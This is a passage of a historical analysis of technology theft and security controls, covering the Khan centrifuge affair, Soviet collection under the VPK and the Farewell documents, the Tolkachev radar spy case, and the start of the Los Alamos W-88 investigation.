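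In the public version of the inquiry's report, which parliament received in 1980, the investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or given them to a foreign power. They found it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The public version left out the 4-M. The government released a fuller text, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), only in December 2005.

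A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison for trying to obtain secret information. The case rested on two letters in which Khan asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005). An appeals court overturned the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Prosecutors decided in 1986 not to retry him, partly because Pakistan would not extradite him. Yet Khan later visited the Netherlands at least three times with official permission.

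Ruud Lubbers, who had been economic affairs minister in the mid-1970s and prime minister from 1982, offered another explanation in August 2005. He said the CIA had pressed the Dutch not to arrest Khan and later not to summon him again, supposedly to watch what Pakistan was doing. The New York Times had reported a similar claim in December 2004.

Justice minister Piet Hein Donner rejected this, telling parliament that the full transcript showed Lubbers speculating about what could have happened. Donner also thought foreign intelligence services were unlikely to have approached an economic affairs minister, and pointed out that the criminal case had already begun when Lubbers became prime minister. Remkes said Dutch intelligence knew of no such American request, though he would not rule out contacts with foreign services about Khan.

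Donner's point about timing answers only half of the claim. Lubbers was in office when prosecutors dropped the case in 1986, so he might have known about pressure at that stage. But he was speaking about twenty years later, and he had reason to blame Washington because his old ministry had been responsible for requesting security checks on centrifuge staff. The court's file on Khan has also disappeared. Archive inspectors thought officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but nobody had recorded the destruction. Ordinary failures by FDO and the Dutch authorities are enough to explain how Khan got away in 1975, whether or not the CIA later intervened.

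### Buying the parts

Khan's letters show that he went home without some of what he needed. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economic affairs minister, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints. Brinkhorst thought Khan had left with contacts among Urenco's suppliers and had reconstructed much of the technology from what he had learned.

Others thought he had taken more. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, cites a 1979 Washington Post report that Khan left with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints". In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote that centrifuges found in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen the drawings. The trade journal Nuclear Fuel found that Pakistan's first model, the P-1, resembled the 4-M in several details, such as a rotor tube made from four segments. Its second model, the P-2, followed the German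 G-2. These similarities are better evidence than a minister's assurances, and they suggest that Khan carried away detailed designs, whether as copies, in notes or in his memory.

Even with complete drawings, Pakistan would still have needed special metals, precisely made parts, and the tacit knowledge of people who had built centrifuges. Khan already knew which European companies made the parts. The Dutch government still treated this information as sensitive in 2005, when it was about thirty years old. When it released the inquiry's report that year, it blacked out the suppliers' names because, as Brinkhorst explained, the names and the descriptions of the parts added up to a kind of shopping list.

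One Dutch order alone was for 6,500 specially hard tubes, according to *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy The Hague, 1980), a cable about their supplier. SP names the transmission maker Van Doorne's Transmissie as a producer of tubes for the centrifuge. FDO's former lawyer said the company itself sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly there on holiday. Prosecutors took both companies to court, and both were acquitted in 1984.

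Khan's most useful supplier was Henk Slebos, a friend from his student days in Delft. In 1974 Slebos became commercial director of a company that did explosive welding for Urenco's Dutch branch. He delivered samples to FDO, where Khan sometimes received them. Slebos's boss, Nico Zondag, said he fired him in 1976 after Urenco managers had complained three times about Slebos's curiosity. Slebos flew to Pakistan later that year. He testified in court that Khan had asked him in early 1977 to supply an enrichment laboratory, and that he had supplied it regularly since.

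By his own account, Slebos delivered everything from electronics to construction materials, "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in". This was partly true. Many centrifuge parts also had civilian uses, and export rules did not cover everything a determined buyer might need. Dutch officials admitted to the US Embassy in The Hague that they often could not control engineering advice, even when they knew it was for a sensitive nuclear plant. Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of nuclear black markets for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, noted in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (2007) that the wider trade often broke no explicit law and exploited gaps in export controls.

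Besides exploiting these gaps, Slebos used front companies and disguised the contents and destinations of shipments, Slijper writes. In 1985 a court sentenced him to 12 months in prison for illegal exports, but in the end he received only a fine.

There was at least one more warning. Zondag said that Slebos tried to recruit him and once planned to take a suitcase of centrifuge drawings to Pakistan. Zondag told security staff at Urenco's Dutch branch. As he remembered it, they suggested that he go along and grab the suitcase. Slebos changed his plans and flew from Cologne instead of Amsterdam, and apparently no one tried to stop him.

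### The sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

By the time Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Khan was a national hero and had been selling centrifuge technology abroad for years. His network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya over almost two decades, according to the IPI, a New York policy institute that hosted a launch of the IISS study. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* reports that the network sold parts as well as designs and had its own transport system. Libya also received a bomb design that China had given Pakistan in the early 1980s, according to RUSI's *The Khan network*, so Khan was passing on secrets from at least two countries.

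In October 2003 the authorities seized the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying five containers of enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear program two months later. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and took sole responsibility. He admitted to sales between 1986 and 1993, but the ship's cargo shows that the trade had continued for another ten years.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned Khan and confined him to his home, where American and international investigators could not question him. It is still unclear how much Pakistan's governments knew about the sales, and whether they quietly approved them or had lost control of Khan. Either way, the Netherlands and its partners had no say over where the technology went after it reached Pakistan.

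Libya still had to import heavy equipment by ship, which the authorities could intercept. Someone reselling stolen model weights could send the file over a network, without a physical shipment.

The seizure exposed the network. The IISS identified about 40 people who had worked with Khan, but only a few were in prison by 2007, Agence France-Presse reported. Investigators believed that none of the 40 were still in the business, but they were less sure about associates they had never identified.

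## Soviet technology collection, academic exchanges and the Farewell documents

Khan decided for himself which centrifuge parts and documents to look for, while the Soviet Union had a bureaucracy for such decisions. In the 1970s it drew up lists of Western technology for its whole arms industry, and hundreds of its intelligence officers worked abroad to collect the items listed. Western governments knew little about this system until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel codenamed Farewell, began working for French intelligence, which he supplied with 4,000 documents.

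The fullest public description is the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The paper is unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent someone a copy and told them they might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). Many of the paper's figures come from internal Soviet reports, which Vetrov was in a position to supply.

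### The ordering system

Soviet engineers at a design bureau who needed, for example, a better memory for a cruise missile's computer would request a Western one from the Military Industrial Commission. The commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and included the heads of the main arms ministries. It turned the requests it approved into a list of requirements, gave each one a priority and a budget, and chose which agencies would collect it. An entry could also name the Western company that had the item, and sometimes a person. The VPK had about half a billion rubles a year to spend, which the Department of Defense put at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.

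The KGB gave its share of the work to Directorate T, a unit the Soviet leadership had set up in 1970. Nearly 300 of Directorate T's roughly 1,000 officers served abroad in what the KGB called Line X, and most of those had scientific training. They posed as science attachés, trade officials or members of academic exchanges. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad. It probably filled two to ten times as many orders as the KGB for several of the most important arms ministries.

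The State Committee for Science and Technology processed the incoming material and monitored how industry used it. The ministries reported their gains, and the VPK compiled them each year for the Communist Party's leaders. The committee also arranged scientific agreements with Western governments. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the committee turned to the intelligence services when open and legal methods failed.

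The KGB and GRU also passed orders to their East European allies, whom Westerners tended to see as less of a threat. The Polish service ran William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, from 1978 to 1981. The US Department of Defense estimated that his documents advanced Soviet technology by about five years. East Germany, which was copying Western chips for its own industry, had one of the most successful services.

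A separate program bought factory equipment in bulk, often through front companies and brokers like those who supplied Khan. In about ten years it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment. The Department of Defense largely attributed the shrinking of the West's lead in microelectronics, from 10–12 years to 4–6 years, to this equipment.

### Volumes and savings

Around 1980, the VPK's collectors acquired 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents a year. About 90 percent of the documents were unclassified. NASA's reports and the studies it funded were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and they saved Soviet engineers years of work on a space shuttle very similar to the American one.

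Counting documents overstates the importance of open sources. Soviet officials rated only 5 to 10 percent of the orders their collectors filled as highly significant for military research. About three-quarters of the material from these highly rated orders was probably classified, subject to export controls or otherwise restricted. Intelligence services filled about 90 percent of them. Soviet military projects used about half of all the equipment collected but only a fifth of the documents.

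The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, or about $2.2 billion at the exchange rate the Department of Defense used. One of the most successful thefts was of documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet industry estimated that these documents had saved five years of development and $55 million worth of research, including more than a thousand person-years of scientific work.

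These estimates came from officials who had asked for the material and presumably wanted more of it. The Department of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but still thought the totals were conservative. The totals probably left out capital costs, such as new buildings and equipment. The American side also had a reason to stress the losses, because the paper argued for tighter export controls. When the paper was released, the Pentagon official Richard Perle said the Soviet effort was "vastly greater than was previously believed", according to the press report *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*.

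Other claims are harder to assess. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year supposedly benefited from Western technology, but the benefit was usually a higher "technical level", which could mean almost anything. Only about a hundred projects a year changed direction because of the collected material. According to the paper, Soviet weapons also became more sophisticated but took about as long as before to reach the armed forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* put the total savings at far more than $100 billion, over forty times what the ministries claimed for those five years. Even if that estimate covers a much longer period, the Soviet figures give it little support.

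### Visiting scholars and conferences

The United States and the Soviet Union signed 11 agreements on scientific cooperation in 1972, during détente. Line X put its own people into the delegations that followed. In *Duping the Soviets*, Gus Weiss (1996) describes several cases from his time working on technology policy at the White House. About a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another group obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, it made a legal request to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

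Longer visits gave Soviet researchers more time to learn. One program brought up to 50 Soviet graduate students and young academics to the United States each year, for nine months to a year. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that 90 percent of them worked in science or engineering. Most of the Americans who went to the Soviet Union in exchange studied the humanities or social sciences.

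A US interagency committee screened these visits. It formally reviewed about 7 percent of the proposed programs and found significant problems in about a third of those. It usually suggested changing the visitor's program or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

The VPK also listed at least 35 conferences worldwide to exploit. Circuit designs that the GRU collected from the International Radar Conference helped with satellite radar. The KGB used a conference on integrated optics to help Soviet engineers develop new devices for fibre-optic communications. Soviet officials credited seven conferences with saving about 100 person-years of research, roughly a tenth of what they credited to the F-18 documents. Meetings also let intelligence officers get to know potential recruits, which is why Chinese intelligence later invited jet engine specialists to give talks.

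Between the late 1970s and early 1980s, the number of American universities on the Soviet lists rose from about 20 to more than 60. The Department of Defense named many of them:

| What Soviet planners wanted | Universities named |
|---|---|
| Strong, light or heat-resistant alloys | Carnegie-Mellon, Cincinnati, Kentucky, MIT, Michigan, Wisconsin |
| Methods for evaluating space, aviation and missile concepts | Caltech, Harvard, MIT |
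| High-speed aerodynamics | Caltech, MIT, Polytechnic Institute of New York, Princeton, Stanford |
| Hydraulic controls for aircraft and the Soviet shuttle | Kansas, MIT, Ohio State, Penn State |
| Research relevant to laser and particle-beam weapons | Denver, MIT, Princeton |

Most of this was applied engineering, not basic science. A university's place on the Soviet lists showed that planners were interested in its work, not that they had obtained it. Universities with the most listed research also tended to receive more visitors from the relevant fields, but the Department of Defense had little evidence that anyone had told particular scholars to collect information for military projects.

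### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1982 some officials wanted to restrict unclassified research as well as secrets. The National Academies asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to weigh the risks. US intelligence agencies gave the panel secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances saw more.

The National Academies panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The panel saw "no documented examples" of open communication causing a loss critical to national security. Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, had told the Senate that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations acquired about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union obtained, and that scientists and students on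 exchanges supplied only a small percentage.

The agencies described some visitors who had abused their status. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field or tried to evade travel restrictions, and one or two had clearly broken the law. But some intelligence officials thought it suspicious for a visitor to spend too much time in the library. The six cleared members remarked that most American researchers would look suspect by that standard.

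Supporters of tighter controls could answer that the lack of evidence meant little. A special intelligence committee had begun studying technology losses only in late 1981, and it was very hard to trace an idea from an American laboratory to a Soviet weapon. A visitor who spent a year with a research team could also learn its techniques without taking any documents. The panel itself worried about this kind of tacit knowledge, especially in chip-making, where university research was moving close to industrial production. Visitors could also identify American scientists for Soviet intelligence to recruit. Any secrets those scientists later passed on would count as espionage, even though the exchange had made it possible.

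Supporters of openness argued that controls would slow American research as well as Soviet research. Scientists need to see one another's results to find mistakes and build on what works. In the early 1950s, American researchers shared what they knew about transistors, which the panel credited with helping the US electronics industry take the lead. Americans wrote only about 37 percent of the articles in leading scientific journals, so the Soviet Union could get much of what it wanted elsewhere. It also had trouble using what it got, because secrecy separated its scientists from its weapons designers. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research.

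Figures in the 1985 Department of Defense paper later supported the Corson panel's main finding. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees that collected mostly by open means filled about 20 percent of the VPK's orders but supplied only about 5 percent of the most significant technology. These figures are a rough measure of what academic exchanges contributed, because they leave out what the KGB and GRU gathered at conferences or while posing as scholars and include some material unrelated to universities. Still, the panel's conclusion would be overturned only if exchanges accounted for a large part of what the intelligence services collected.

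The panel would have allowed some limits on unclassified work, but only if the technology was advancing quickly, had military uses, would soon benefit the Soviet Union, and was not available from a country with weaker controls. The government could then bar citizens of certain countries from a project. It could also take 60 days to request changes to a paper, but could not require them.

Three years later President Ronald Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), left out this middle category. It said the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to control such research had to classify it, and had to consider classification before awarding the money.

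The directive made an exception for restrictions already in US law, including export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memo left a loophole. The directive also defined fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, so a frontier lab's unpublished training methods would not qualify.

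Recent US rules focus on who takes part in research. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says research should remain open, but proposes denying funding for fundamental research to high-risk organisations, including listed Chinese military companies. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 stops the Pentagon from funding universities that do fundamental research with certain listed institutions.

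### Vetrov and the expulsions

Vetrov was a 53-year-old engineer who evaluated the material Directorate T collected. The job required him to know what the directorate had ordered and received, so compartmentalization did little to limit what he could take. He gave France the names of more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West, along with more than 100 leads to their sources.

Weiss writes that Vetrov volunteered for ideological reasons, though he may have had others. He also already had a contact in France, according to Oleson (2024) in *Farewell Dossier*. When Vetrov was in Paris, a Frenchman who worked with the DST, France's counterespionage service, had helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials.

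President François Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov in July 1981. A few American officials, including Weiss, had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had an organised plan to acquire Western technology. When they asked for help investigating it, intelligence officials told them there was no evidence and no requirement to look for any, although those same intelligence officials were responsible for setting the requirements.

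The CIA sent its deputy director to Europe to warn allied governments. Weiss says the warnings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, Line X collapsed in Europe, and Soviet technology collection never recovered. In 1985, however, the Department of Defense expected Soviet collectors to fill more than 5,000 orders between 1981 and 1985, up from 3,500 in the previous five years.

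Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since many of the department's figures predate the large expulsions of 1983. Weiss was also describing the success of an operation he had helped plan, while the Pentagon was warning of a continuing threat. But Vetrov worked for the KGB, and the GRU was the larger supplier to several arms ministries. The expulsions probably seriously damaged Line X without stopping Soviet collection as a whole.

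Western governments also used what they had learned to expand the embargo list of COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. Weiss says Vetrov's reports persuaded the drafters of Reagan's January 1983 directive on the Soviet Union to emphasise preventing technology losses. The Soviet Union could replace expelled officers, but their replacements would still find it harder to buy equipment that more countries had agreed not to sell.

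Vetrov's spying ended in early 1982, when he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park and wounded a woman. Investigators then discovered his work for France, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

### Doctored technology

The lists Vetrov supplied showed what Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the United States should provide some of these products with hidden faults, so that they would seem genuine when they reached the Soviet Union but fail later. American officials had already tried a simpler trick on a front company that was buying an embargoed computer, intercepting the shipping container and replacing the computer with sandbags.

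The CIA and the Defense Department ran the new program with help from the FBI and American companies. They matched items on the lists with altered versions and arranged for Soviet collectors to find them. Weiss says faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

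Weiss thought the plan would help the United States even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything Line X had collected. This is plausible, since Moscow had earlier distrusted stolen atomic secrets. In that case Moscow could check Fuchs's reports against Hall's, but a buyer with a single smuggled chip might have nothing to compare it with.

Feeding false material to a thief is a sound idea, but the program's effect is uncertain. Weiss says the Soviets never detected it, which would mean it never caused the general distrust he hoped for. Once the KGB knew about Vetrov, it also had good reason to suspect that Western intelligence had its lists. Weiss cites no Soviet records of the failures he describes, so his account is weak evidence of how much harm the program did.

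The best-known story about the program is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had planted faulty control software on a Siberian gas pipeline, causing "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" (quoted in The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*). Nobody had publicly disclosed the sabotage before, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*.

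Weiss had described the program eight years earlier. He mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but no sabotaged software and no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region in 1982, called Reed's story "rubbish". In a statement quoted in the online discussion *Did the CIA blow up a Siberian pipeline in 1982*, he said there had been an explosion but poor construction had caused it. As a former KGB officer, he had an obvious reason to deny being fooled. Sources also disagree about the date. SOFREP's *The Myth of the CIA and the Trans-Siberian Pipeline Explosion* places the supposed blast in June 1982, while the National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) places it around Halloween. Either date would have given the CIA less than a year after Weiss's meeting with Casey to prepare the software, get it to Soviet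 buyers and have them install it.

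## Adolf Tolkachev: an American spy inside a Soviet radar institute

Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who worked on fighter aircraft radar, gave secret documents to the CIA from 1979 to 1985. He worked at a closed military institute in Moscow, in a police state that watched foreigners, opened letters and executed spies. Few Western laboratories could impose such conditions, so his case is a good test of how well strict controls work against a trusted employee.

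Nearly all the evidence about Tolkachev has passed through the CIA. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), published in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, draws on classified CIA files. Barry Royden had been one of the agency's senior counterintelligence officers. The journalist David Hoffman later based his book *The Billion Dollar Spy* partly on 944 pages of CIA cables, which the agency redacted before releasing.

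### Two years of refusals

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to an American diplomat's car at a Moscow petrol station and left a note asking for a confidential meeting. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in the city. Tolkachev approached him three more times by May, but CIA headquarters forbade any reply.

CIA headquarters suspected a trap. The KGB often sent the agency false volunteers, known as dangles, to identify its officers for expulsion and learn its methods. The CIA also wanted to avoid an incident before the new secretary of state visited Moscow. Tolkachev understood that the CIA could not tell whether he was genuine without his name, but he was afraid to put it on paper.

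That December he sent two typed pages about a Soviet aircraft's electronics. CIA analysts found them interesting but doubted they would do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and headquarters refused again. In February 1978 the Pentagon happened to ask the CIA for this kind of information. On 1 March Tolkachev handed over his name, his employer's name and 11 pages of notes, and said he would give up if nobody answered. A CIA officer telephoned him four days later, and they first met on New Year's Day 1979.

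The KGB's habit of sending false volunteers to the CIA helped delay Tolkachev for nearly two years, even though the KGB did not know he was trying to spy. The delay almost made him give up, which his institute's rules never did.

### Motives and vetting

Tolkachev called himself "a dissident at heart". Stalin's police had executed his wife's mother and sent his wife's father to a labour camp, and he told the CIA several times that this was a key reason for his spying. He also cited the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Alexander Solzhenitsyn as influences. According to *What made this man betray his country* (Hoffman, 2015), an excerpt from Hoffman's book, he first considered distributing protest leaflets. After a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976, Tolkachev's institute had to redesign the aircraft's radar. Tolkachev realised that the papers in his desk could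 do far more harm than leaflets.

He wanted money too. He once asked for a sum with "six zeroes", then admitted this was unrealistic and said he wanted proof that the CIA valued his work. He and the CIA settled on a salary equal to the US president's, most of which the CIA would hold for him abroad. Royden accepts that recognition mattered more to him than wealth. But Tolkachev kept bargaining over the exchange rate, and he bought a car and a country house. In December 1979 alone the CIA gave him more than 100,000 rubles, which would have taken him about 24 years to earn at the institute. There is no sign that anyone there asked where his money came from. Tolkachev also said that the institute's security staff, in one of their regular briefings to the scientists, had told him how much the Americans paid Belenko.

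Vetting could have picked up his family's history. His wife, Natasha, worked at the same institute, where colleagues knew what she thought of the Soviet system. In 1968 she was the only person in her group to vote against a resolution supporting the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities were not obviously careless in letting the couple keep their jobs, because Stalin's police had killed or imprisoned so many people that a ban on the victims' relatives would also have removed many loyal engineers.

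Hoffman writes that Natasha found her husband's camera in 1981 and made him promise to stop spying. Royden, writing earlier, thought she never knew. If Hoffman is right, she kept the secret for about four years, because she feared what the KGB would do to the family and hated the Soviet state even more than her husband did.

### The institute's controls

The institute kept its photocopiers locked up, as Hoffman told NPR in *From Blueprints To Betrayal* (2015). Its library recorded who borrowed each secret document, and anyone who wanted another institute's papers needed that institute's written permission. Guards checked passes at the entrance. Tolkachev shared an open office with 24 other people. Royden mentions no informers among them, but Tolkachev worried that a colleague would catch him with secret papers, and he asked the CIA for a reserve of cash to bribe his way out.

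These rules did more to record access than to limit it for a man with a top-secret clearance. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015), a review of Hoffman's book, notes that Tolkachev admitted having no professional need for the vast majority of the documents he photographed. The library lent them to him anyway, but he knew that its records would make him the leading suspect if the KGB learned of a leak. In 1981 the CIA forged a clean borrowing record for him, and he replaced the real one with it.

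At first, staff could borrow as many documents as they liked if they returned them the same day. Tolkachev took papers home at lunchtime, photographed them and brought them back. The institute changed its rules several times over the next few years, and Royden's figures show how the amount of film changed with them.

| When he delivered the film | Rules at the time | Film delivered |
|---|---|---|
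| October and December 1979 | Borrowers could leave the building with their passes | More than 150 rolls |
| February 1980 | Borrowers had to leave their passes at the library | Four miniature cameras, about 400 frames |
| June 1980 | The institute had dropped the pass rule | Almost 200 rolls |
| December 1981 and February 1982 | The pass rule was back | Several rolls, then more than a dozen |
| March and April 1983 | Staff gave up their passes whenever they left, and needed written permission to go out except at lunch | More than a dozen rolls each time |
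| April and October 1984 | The same rules, after a leak inquiry; the CIA had also told him to stop taking papers home | Fewer than 100 frames each time |

If each roll held the usual 36 exposures, the June 1980 delivery came to about 7,000 frames. Each delivery in 1984 was less than 2 percent of that. The institute could have achieved much of this reduction earlier by keeping the pass rule, but it dropped the rule after a few months. Most of the staff were women who needed to shop at lunchtime, and the library closed for lunch, so those who had borrowed documents couldn't get their passes back in time to go out.

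Tighter rules also made spying more dangerous. Tolkachev had to take photographs inside the institute, where somebody might walk in. He and the CIA held several extra meetings to perfect a forged pass, and the agency then suspended contact for months because it thought they were meeting too often. The institute introduced new passes soon after the forgery was good enough to use. In January 1985 he handed over film of what he called "very important documents" about fighters planned for the 1990s, but the pictures, taken indoors on a cloudy day, were unreadable.

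Fear of discovery also disrupted Tolkachev's spying. In April 1983 the institute's security staff urgently requested a list of everyone who knew about a new target-recognition system for fighters. Tolkachev had given the CIA information on it the month before. He burned his spying equipment and expected to be arrested at any moment. The inquiry did not identify him, but he had no film to deliver when he next met the CIA in November.

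CIA headquarters argued that Tolkachev's March report could not have leaked because the agency had not shared it with anyone outside until June. Royden notes that this argument ignored the possibility of a leak from inside the CIA.

The controls therefore slowed Tolkachev down considerably, but he had already delivered about 350 rolls of film by June 1980, when the rules were often loose. The amount of film is also a poor measure of what he gave away. In May 1979, American military analysts said his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. Almost all his film until then had been unreadable, so they were relying mainly on his handwritten notes, which included formulas, diagrams and specifications. The library's rules could not stop him from remembering what he read. After the 1983 inquiry, the CIA told him to depend mostly on notes written at home, and he delivered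 dozens more pages.

### What the United States gained

Tolkachev's documents described Soviet radars and missiles still in development, in detail that satellites and intercepted signals could not provide. American engineers could start work on countermeasures years early. In December 1979, the Defense Department told the CIA that his reports had led the Air Force to completely reverse direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its newest fighters. A 1980 CIA memo estimated that even if the Soviet Union caught him, it would need at least eight to ten years to replace what he had compromised. A Defense Department task force was still working through his material around 1990.

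The best-known figure is the Air Force's estimate that Tolkachev had saved it $2 billion in research and development. Murphy dates the estimate to 1980. *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic, 2016), a review of Hoffman's book in the CIA's journal, gives mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. Neither source explains how the Air Force arrived at the figure. Any such estimate depends on guessing which projects the Air Force would otherwise have pursued, and for how long.

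The Air Force's estimate is somewhat more credible than one from the CIA because the Air Force did not run the operation. But it was receiving the intelligence and wanted more, which gave it a reason to estimate high. The CIA had an even stronger reason to repeat a large number, since Murphy reports that senior officials credited Tolkachev with justifying the agency's entire budget to Congress. The $2 billion figure is best read as a sign that the people using his reports found them extremely useful.

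Hoffman also cites air combat as evidence of Tolkachev's value. American fighters shot down 39 of Iraq's Soviet-built aircraft in 1991 without losing any, and the total rises to 48 without a loss when the fighting in the Balkans is included. Dujmovic finds this persuasive as long as Tolkachev is only one of many causes. It is still weak evidence, because nobody can separate Tolkachev's contribution from the effects of better training or better aircraft.

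The Soviet side left more independent evidence. In September 1986, KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that Tolkachev had "handed over very important military-technical secrets to the enemy". The National Security Archive (2016), which published an English translation of the transcript, says it first appeared as an exhibit in a 1992 Russian court case. Chebrikov gave no estimate of the damage, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate a loss the KGB had failed to prevent.

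Benjamin Fischer (2015), a former chief historian of the CIA, rejects the whole story and calls Tolkachev "a figment of the KGB's creation and the CIA's imagination". False volunteers were common enough to make this worth considering, and the CIA had worried for two years that Tolkachev was one. But the KGB would have had to mislead the Soviet leadership in private as well as the Americans. According to a Pentagon memo from March 1979, all of Tolkachev's early information matched what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. The KGB could have managed that only by giving away many real secrets. Fischer also argued that Tolkachev lived too far from work to photograph documents at lunchtime, but Hoffman found that the walk took 20 minutes.

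### Howard and Ames

The KGB most likely learned about Tolkachev from Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained to work with him in Moscow. The agency told Howard about the operation in early 1983, before he had passed the security checks for his posting. He then failed lie-detector tests and admitted to misconduct. The CIA fired him that April, according to Royden, or that June, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Ex-CIA Agent Gets Refuge in Moscow*.

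Howard was angry about his dismissal and drank heavily. That summer he telephoned the CIA's Moscow office more than once, and its chief recognised the calls as a sign that he might betray secrets. The KGB defector Vitaly Yurchenko said that a former CIA employee had contacted the KGB in Austria in September 1984, and investigators quickly identified him as Howard. According to press accounts, Howard met KGB officers again in Vienna in April 1985. Royden has little doubt that Howard gave Tolkachev away but cannot say at which meeting. Howard fled to the Soviet Union and denied the betrayal until his death in 2002.

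The Los Angeles Times reported that President Reagan's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised both the CIA and the FBI for not being tough enough on Howard. The CIA had compartmentalised the operation carefully, but it had to tell several officers about Tolkachev because the KGB might be following any one of them on a given night. That justified briefing Howard eventually, but not before the checks were finished. After the agency fired him, he still knew what he had been told.

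The KGB arrested Tolkachev at a roadblock on 9 June 1985, according to a photo caption published by the Illinois broadcaster WILL. Four days later it seized the CIA man who had come to meet him. Soviet authorities executed Tolkachev on 24 September 1986.

His institute's controls had therefore not caught him. Like Fuchs, who was exposed by decoded Soviet telegrams, Tolkachev was vulnerable because the service he spied for had to keep information about him. He would probably have been caught soon even if Howard had stayed silent, because Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who volunteered to spy for the KGB in April 1985, also gave it Tolkachev's name. Ames says he did not hand over everything he knew until June, which may have been after Tolkachev's arrest. The FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H.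 Ames Espionage Case* (1994), so he spied for longer than Tolkachev had.

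## The Los Alamos investigation of the 1990s and the cost of suspecting the wrong people

After the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994, Congress required government agencies to alert the FBI when they learned that secrets might have reached a foreign power. The following year the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded that China had secret data on the W-88, the most modern US warhead. Investigators looking for the source focused on one Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee. They never showed that he had given China the W-88 data, and for years they failed to notice that he was copying weapons files.

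### The W-88 and the Cox report

The W-88, an American nuclear warhead, fits in a cone less than six feet tall and explodes with about 30 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. By 1995 some American scientists were worried by how quickly Chinese warheads were improving. That summer a Chinese citizen gave the US government papers that included a chart of data on American warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person. It is unclear why China would reveal what it knew, but American experts found that some of the data was genuine and still secret.

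According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), the experts agreed that China had made rapid progress and had American secrets, but disagreed about whether the secrets explained the progress. If they did, investigators should look for someone who had handed over much of the W-88 design, but otherwise the data might have come in small pieces from many people and places.

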